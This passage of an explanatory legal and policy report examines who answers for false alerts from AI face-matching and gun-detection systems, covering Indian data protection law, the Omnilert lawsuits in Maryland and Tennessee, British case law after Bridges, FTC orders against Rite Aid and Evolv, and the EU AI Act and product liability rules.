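Five days later the court set up a committee under a retired judge, R. Subhash Reddy, to examine the policing of the protests. *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India & Ors* (Supreme Court of India, 2026) lists the issues, which include surveillance of protesters, visible nameplates for officers, compensation for victims of police abuse, and violence against the police. N. Hariharan, one of the lawyers, objected that a committee can't decide whether face matching is constitutional, Live Law (2026) reported. The chief justice answered that the court could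 examine the question after hearing the committee's opinion.

### The data protection law

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 is only partly in force, and even the full Act will do little for someone wrongly flagged by police. The provisions creating its regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect in November 2025. Since 13 November 2026, companies have been able to apply to become consent managers, which help people give and withdraw permission to use their data. The main duties and penalties start on 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026).

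The Data Protection Board of India had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, a ministry official said in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The ministry had invited applications in May. Yet in August, Chaudhary (2026) pointed out in *India's Data Protection Board* that courts were already referring people to the Board.

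The Act's exemptions are a more lasting problem. When an organisation processes data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence, section 17 removes most of its duties, including the duty to make sure that data is accurate before using it to make a decision about someone. The person also loses the rights to see, correct and erase the data. The central government can exempt a state body from the whole Act on grounds such as public order.

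Police who rely on the narrower exemption must still keep data secure. So from May 2027, the shopkeeper might have a case if his picture leaked from the control room, but not if the police used it to arrest the wrong man. Any penalty would go to the government, because the Act gives victims no compensation.

### Compensation and complaints

Constitutional compensation avoids part of the problem of many hands. The claim is against the state, so the shopkeeper wouldn't have to show whether the operator, the software or the watchlist was most to blame. In 1983 the Supreme Court ordered Bihar to pay Rudul Sah, whom the state had kept in jail for 14 years after his acquittal. In *Nilabati Behera* (1993), a case about a death in custody, the Court held that the state can't escape such claims by pleading sovereign immunity.

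He would still have to show that the police violated his rights, and a wrong alert doesn't prove that. If a judge accepts an 80% match as reasonable suspicion, his arrest may have been lawful. Courts also generally reserve this compensation for clear and serious violations. A night in a cell without legal grounds might qualify, but a five-minute stop almost certainly wouldn't.

The next option is to file a complaint. In *Prakash Singh* (2006), the Supreme Court ordered every state to create police complaints authorities, with district bodies to handle complaints against officers up to deputy superintendent and a state body for more senior ones. Many states have only partly complied. Human rights commissions can also investigate and recommend compensation, but they can't force a government to pay.

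These bodies were designed for misconduct such as beatings and extortion. They are less suited to cases where an officer acts on a false match. The officer may have done nothing wrong, and the person who chose the match threshold may never have met the victim.

### Finding out that there was an alert

All these remedies assume the shopkeeper knows why the police stopped him. In Lucknow, a patrol sends a case to the police station only if it arrests someone, according to the Pulitzer Center story. If officers question a man and let him go, the station may have no record of the stop. The control room may still have the alert, but he would have to know to ask for it.

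In June 2025, reporters from The Wire requested information about the databases connected to Lucknow's cameras. The state's police chief passed the request to the Special Task Force, a separate police unit, which had not replied when the story appeared almost five months later. The legal deadline for such requests is normally 30 days.

Uttar Pradesh police had earlier used face matching in an operation that led to more than 1,100 arrests after protests against a citizenship law. The police chief at the time, O.P. Singh, said the software had prevented wrongful arrests but refused to say how many of the arrests came from it, according to Inc42's *What's Wrong With UP's AI-Based Facial Recognition System For Women?*. Without that number, nobody could check his claim, and the people arrested could not tell whether a match had played a part.

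Police may combine several sources, which makes a match even harder to trace. Live Law's *Student Protest Violence* (2026) reported that when a lawyer told the Supreme Court the government had identified protesters through face matching, Mehta answered that it had also used social media "and other things". If police find someone through a false match and then look for supporting evidence online, the case file may contain only the online evidence.

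Getting the footage can be just as difficult. In October 2026, the Telangana High Court dismissed a man's request for camera recordings of its own premises (Vamshidhar, 2026, *HC Says CCTV Footage Of Court Cannot Be Provided To Individuals*). Courts have their own security concerns, so the decision may not apply to street cameras. The Supreme Court ordered the police to preserve CCTV, drone and body camera recordings and wireless messages from the 2026 protests (Live Law, 2026), but someone stopped on an ordinary day has no such order to rely on.

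The procedure proposed in Rahim's petition would help by letting people who were at Jantar Mantar ask whether the police had matched their faces, see the similarity score, request deletion and appeal to an independent authority. The police could reasonably delay an answer that would warn a suspect. A simpler measure for ordinary stops would be to give the person a slip with the alert's number and the time.

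Anyone seeking the recording of a false alert needs to act quickly, because Bengaluru limits storage of flagged footage to 60 days. If an official takes the full 30 days to refuse a request, the person has at most another 30 to appeal before the recording could be deleted.

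## Who answers for a wrong alert in the United States, Britain and the EU?

No American, British or EU law gives people a specific right to compensation for a false alert. They have to rely on older claims, such as false imprisonment and negligence, or on new EU rules about defective products, which apply to software sold there after 9 December 2026. Some systems need accuracy tests, but hardly anyone has to publish how often alerts are wrong.

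### Two lawsuits over opposite errors

Four students from Kenwood High School sued Omnilert over the false alert about a bag of crisps. A student who was shot at Antioch High School in Nashville also sued the company, because its system didn't detect the attacker's gun.

| | Kenwood | Antioch |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 17 November 2026, Circuit Court for Baltimore County, Maryland | 1 May 2026, Davidson County Circuit Court, Tennessee |
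| Defendants | Omnilert, the county, its school board, individual school and police officials | Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed the system |
| Main claims | Negligence, false arrest, false imprisonment, unreasonable search and seizure | Defective design, failure to warn, misleading marketing; negligent installation |
| Remedy sought | Compensatory and punitive damages, and a court order | Compensatory and triple damages, and legal fees |

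The Kenwood students allege that Omnilert provided its service negligently, that school officials lacked adequate procedures and that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, according to *Omnilert*, a page about the case by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. They want the court to bar the county and its schools from using such systems until both have better procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

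Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint's allegation that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". That allegation is overstated, because three officials followed a procedure and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. The students' stronger argument is that the procedure didn't stop others from acting on the cancelled alert. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law also alleges, in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. If the students prove this, the officials would struggle to argue that a false alert was unforeseeable.

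The claims against the police may depend on information the responding officers never had. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that officers can rely on another police department's bulletin if the issuer had reasonable suspicion. Without that suspicion, the stop is unlawful, though the officers may have a good-faith defence. In the Kenwood case, the court may have to decide whether a picture that three reviewers had rejected could still justify suspicion.

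Only one of the four boys was holding the object. Their lawyers argue that police need reasonable suspicion about each person they stop, and that standing near someone flagged in an alert isn't enough. The police could answer that officers facing a possible gunman have to secure the people around him to protect themselves. That argument would justify a brief stop better than it would justify searching everyone's backpacks.

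Omnilert apologised to the students but defended its system. The company said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). Omnilert can also argue that the principal's later report, rather than its alert, caused the armed response. But its reviewers had passed the alert on, and its phone notifications could make a cancellation easy to overlook.

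In the Antioch case, the attacker opened fire in the school cafeteria on 22 January 2025. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded Antonyous Henin, who later sued. A school district spokesperson said the attacker wasn't close enough to a camera for an accurate reading, according to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*.

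Omnilert says the software did not malfunction. In a statement published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company says school officials had put the software on about a quarter of the cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it faced a different part of the room. The company also believes the attacker hid the gun until the shooting. The cafeteria camera later detected guns in police officers' hands, which suggests that the software was working. This does not show that the school understood how little the software covered.

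Failure to warn may therefore be Henin's strongest claim. In Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), the lawyer Timothy Pastore explains that Omnilert could be liable for not telling schools enough about limits such as camera placement and lighting, even if the software worked as designed. Henin would still have to show that a better warning could have prevented his injury. If the attacker hid the gun until he fired, the alert might have come too late even with a camera facing him.

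The company had advertised "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". After the shooting, it removed some of its claims and added warnings about false alerts. Henin's lawyers call this an implicit admission that the old marketing was misleading. Pastore notes that courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of liability, because that would discourage companies from making them. The lawyers could still use the old advertisements.

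Escalante's parents sued the school district, citing lenient discipline of the attacker and failures in school security, according to Campus Safety's *Parents of Antioch High School Shooting Victim File Wrongful Death Lawsuit*. Henin did not sue the district. Neither court appears to have decided whether Omnilert is liable.

### How liability affects the threshold

A company that pays for missed guns but not for false alerts has a reason to set its threshold too low. Let *c*₁ be the average cost to the company of a false alert, and *c*₂ its average cost for a missed gun, including lawsuits and lost customers. If the company wants to minimise its own costs, it will send an alert when the probability of a real gun exceeds

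*c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

This is the earlier rule for responding to alerts, with the company's costs in place of the total harm. Suppose a missed gun does $1 million of harm and a false alert does $1,000 on average, because most false alerts waste only a few minutes but a few lead to an armed stop.

| What the company pays for | Cost per false alert | Cost per missed gun | Sends an alert above |
|---|---|---|---|
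| All the harm | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% of the harm from false alerts, half the harm from missed guns | $10 | $500,000 | 0.002% |
| All the harm from false alerts, 1% of the harm from missed guns | $1,000 | $10,000 | 9% |

In the second row, the company would send alerts that are 50 times less likely to be real than they should be given the total harm, and schools would bear most of that harm. In the third row, it would withhold pictures that were worth checking.

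But a different threshold would probably not have prevented either incident. At Kenwood, the software reportedly gave a 90% probability of a gun, so it would have raised an alert even at a strict threshold. At Antioch, no threshold could have helped if the camera was facing the wrong way. Liability could do more good by pushing companies to disclose blind spots and schools to make sure everyone sees when an alert is cancelled. Neither step requires accepting more missed guns to reduce false alarms, or the reverse.

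American courts sometimes judge negligence by a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose it costs $1 of a dispatcher's time to check whether an alert is still active, and one check in 10,000 prevents an armed response that would do $100,000 of harm. Each check prevents $10 of harm on average, so skipping it would be negligent under the formula.

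### Immunity, caps and a federal shield

Even if the Kenwood students win, Maryland law may limit what public bodies must pay. According to a 2026 Maryland court opinion, a local government's liability generally can't exceed $400,000 for one claim or $800,000 for all claims from the same occurrence. If the court treats the four students' case as one occurrence, they would receive at most $200,000 each on average from the county. Local governments are also exempt from punitive damages.

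Claimants can't collect such a judgment from the county's employees personally unless the employees acted with actual malice, which would be hard to show for an officer who didn't know about the cancellation. School boards have their own rules. The limit of $890,000 per claimant in *Board of Education for Wicomico County v. Rhonda B. Sturm* (2026) applies only to child sexual abuse claims.

Federal law also protects officials through qualified immunity. Someone who sues an official for violating a federal constitutional right has to show that the right was clearly established. Few courts have ruled on stops based on AI alerts, so an officer could argue that no earlier case made the stop clearly unlawful. This defence doesn't protect the county itself.

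These limits give the students a reason to sue Omnilert, even though it is less directly connected to the armed response. They also make the requested court order more important, because it could change procedures for every pupil, whatever damages the students receive.

Omnilert may try to use a separate protection under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 federal law that limits liability for sellers of anti-terrorism technology. Its gun detector received full designation under the Act in March 2025 (SecurityInfoWatch, *Omnilert’s AI gun detection receives full SAFETY Act designation*, 2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said this "eliminates third-party liability" for customers (Security Systems News, *Omnilert’s AI gun detection receives full SAFETY Act designation*).

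Fraser's claim is too broad. According to the Department of Homeland Security, the protection applies only to claims connected with an act of terrorism, and nobody attacked Kenwood. The Antioch shooting happened before the full designation, and the department would also have to class it as terrorism for the protection to apply. Kansas City Defender's *Eight Police Cars Swarm a Black Teen, Guns Drawn* reports critics' objection that a shield written for counterterrorism now covers the surveillance of schoolchildren, but the protection probably doesn't cover a false alert without an attack.

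### What the FTC required of Rite Aid and Evolv

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies without waiting for a victim to sue. In December 2023 it settled a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face matching to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system raised thousands of false alerts and that Rite Aid had not tested its accuracy before using it. In five days, the system raised over 900 alerts across more than 130 stores for a single picture on its watchlist.

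The order banned Rite Aid from using face matching for security or surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. Rite Aid would have to test any other automated biometric security system for errors and bias before using it and at least once a year afterward, and stop using the system if the company couldn't control the risks. It would also have to tell people when it added them to a watchlist, with some exceptions.

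In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv, which sells walk-through weapon scanners, had exaggerated in its advertising how well the scanners could find weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about accuracy and false alarms, and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. It did not ban the scanners or require Evolv to publish error rates.

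The Rite Aid order is the better model for preventing false alerts because it covered testing and use. But it bound only one company, and the FTC has little power over police forces or public schools. The agency's willingness to act can also change with the administration. At a hearing in January 2026, Mark Conway, a Baltimore city councillor, said that agencies such as the FTC had been "hollowed out", according to Kansas City Defender.

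### Bridges and British law since 2020

British courts allow police to use live face matching, but a force must set limits on its use and check the software for bias. These rules come mainly from *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, a Court of Appeal judgment of August 2020. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, objected to police cameras that had probably scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and at a protest.

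The court found three breaches of the law:

- The force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.
- Its data protection assessment did not deal properly with the effects on people's privacy.
- It had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

The court faulted the force for failing to find out whether the software was biased, but did not find that it was. It held that the supplier's refusal to disclose details of the training data did not excuse the force. The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scans had been disproportionate, so the force could resume them after correcting the faults.

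Shaun Thompson, whom London's cameras had wrongly flagged, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, later challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy, arguing that it still left officers too much choice about where to use the cameras. The High Court heard the case in January 2026. The case does not appear to have stopped the force, which kept using the cameras into September.

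A person wrongly detained by police in England can sue for false imprisonment. She has to prove only that officers detained her, and the police must then show that they had a legal reason, such as reasonable suspicion. The force's chief officer is liable for officers' unlawful acts on duty, so she doesn't have to identify which officer was most at fault. Data protection law also allows compensation for distress if the police processed her data unlawfully. But a short, polite stop after a false match may not break either law.

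Suing the software company would be harder. She would have to show that it had been careless and that this had harmed her. Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and doesn't clearly cover software sold without equipment.

The government plans a dedicated statute on face matching and similar technology. The Home Office ran a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, but Parliament does not appear to have passed such a law. Until it does, forces have to rely on *Bridges*, general law and College of Policing guidance. The Metropolitan Police publish their false alerts, but no statute sets a common reporting format or maximum error rate.

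A public register of algorithms has not filled the gap. Police forces don't have to take part, and by 2025 it contained only two records from them, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026).

### What the AI Act bans and what it permits

The EU's AI Act bans some systems regardless of their accuracy. Since February 2025 it has prohibited software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and using software to read emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. The ban on reading emotions would not cover the cameras Lucknow's police proposed, because they were meant for the street.

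Police may use live face matching in public places only if it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific, imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine terrorist threat
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law also has to permit it, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. The police can only look for specific people, so a London watchlist of 15,000 or more faces would be hard to justify. Still, Jorgensen and colleagues report that critics think the exceptions are broad enough to permit much of what the Act appears to restrict.

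The Act classes permitted face matching, most other emotion recognition and several police tools as high-risk. Suppliers must manage known risks, test each system's accuracy, state it in the instructions and design the system to keep logs. Police forces must assign trained people to oversee these systems. Two competent people must separately confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, although national law can exempt the police if this requirement would be disproportionate.

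Software that detects guns, fights or abandoned bags isn't named on the Act's high-risk list, and probably falls outside it unless it also analyses biometric data. In that case, a European school could buy a gun detector like Omnilert's without the accuracy tests the Act requires for face matching.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems described here. Systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply. Even then, police will register high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Suppliers will have to tell buyers how accurate a system is, but police won't have a general duty to publish how many of its alerts were false.

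### What a wrongly detained person gains from the new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older systems remain under the previous rules, although a substantial update could bring them under the new directive.

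The person still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. One false alert wouldn't be enough to prove a defect, since nobody can expect a detector to be perfect. A company's claims about its product can help show what people could expect, so a European claimant could cite a slogan such as "unparalleled reliability" as evidence against the company.

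The directive also makes it easier to obtain evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, which might include its tests or the score behind an alert. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the harm when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

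But the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things people use only for work. Loss of liberty, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't qualify on their own. A pupil in the EU whom police handcuffed after a false gun alert could seek compensation from the manufacturer under the directive if he developed post-traumatic stress, but not merely for spending a night in a cell.

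He could still sue the police under national law, or claim compensation from them for unlawful processing of his personal data. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove negligence involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. It is therefore up to each country's courts to fill the remaining gaps.

### The three systems compared

| | United States | Britain | European Union |
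|---|---|---|---|
| Possible defendants | Police, public bodies and companies, but immunity or caps may protect officials and governments | Police forces; companies for negligence | Police under national law; manufacturers under the new directive |
| What the victim must prove | An unlawful stop, negligence or a defective product, depending on the claim | Detention, which police must then justify; for a company, carelessness that caused harm | Unlawful police action; for a manufacturer, a defect that caused a listed harm |
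| Duty to test | No general federal duty; an FTC order can impose one on a company | Police must check for bias; no set test or error limit | From December 2027 for new high-risk systems |
| Duty to publish false alerts | No general federal duty | None specific to police face matching | No general duty; suppliers must tell buyers about accuracy |

The EU will have the strongest testing rules, but someone detained for only a few hours may have a simpler claim in England. The United States offers the largest potential awards against companies, because juries can add punitive damages. As in India, a victim in any of the three may struggle to find out that software led to the stop.

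### Are some uses wrong at any error rate?

Supporters of bans reject the assumption behind testing and compensation that a sufficiently accurate system would be acceptable. In a 2018 essay, the American scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger called face matching "the perfect tool for oppression" and argued for banning it. If police can identify everyone at a protest without error, they have more power over the protesters than they would with unreliable software. Fewer errors would prevent wrongful arrests, but would not stop people from being afraid to attend.

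Another reason to ban a system is that its purpose may be unacceptable however well it works. Jorgensen and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics to assess 13 uses of AI in British policing. All four groups that rated software for predicting a person's future offending called its risk unacceptable. They objected to the idea of making such predictions, rather than to how a particular tool worked.

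The workshop participants did not support banning live face matching, however. The three groups that rated it chose "medium risk", meaning police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The organisers recruited most participants through a police programme on racial disparities, so they don't represent the public. But many of them already worked on racial bias and had reason to be wary of the technology.

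The main argument against a ban is that it would also give up the benefits. Face matching can help find a missing child or a man wanted for rape, and London's records show that it leads to arrests with few false alerts. A law could permit those uses, require a judge's approval and make police delete other people's scans immediately. Supporters of a ban answer that police would still need the same cameras and software, and could later press for wider powers.

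Bans can be weakened too. New Orleans banned its police from using face matching in 2020, then in 2022 allowed it for investigating violent crimes. But under a ban, officials still have to argue publicly for each exception.

The case for a ban is strongest when there is little evidence that a system prevents harm, as with cameras that judge danger from facial expressions. But if all watchlist matching were banned, police would miss some arrests. Banning it only at peaceful protests would address the most serious objection to accurate face matching while still letting police look for wanted people elsewhere.
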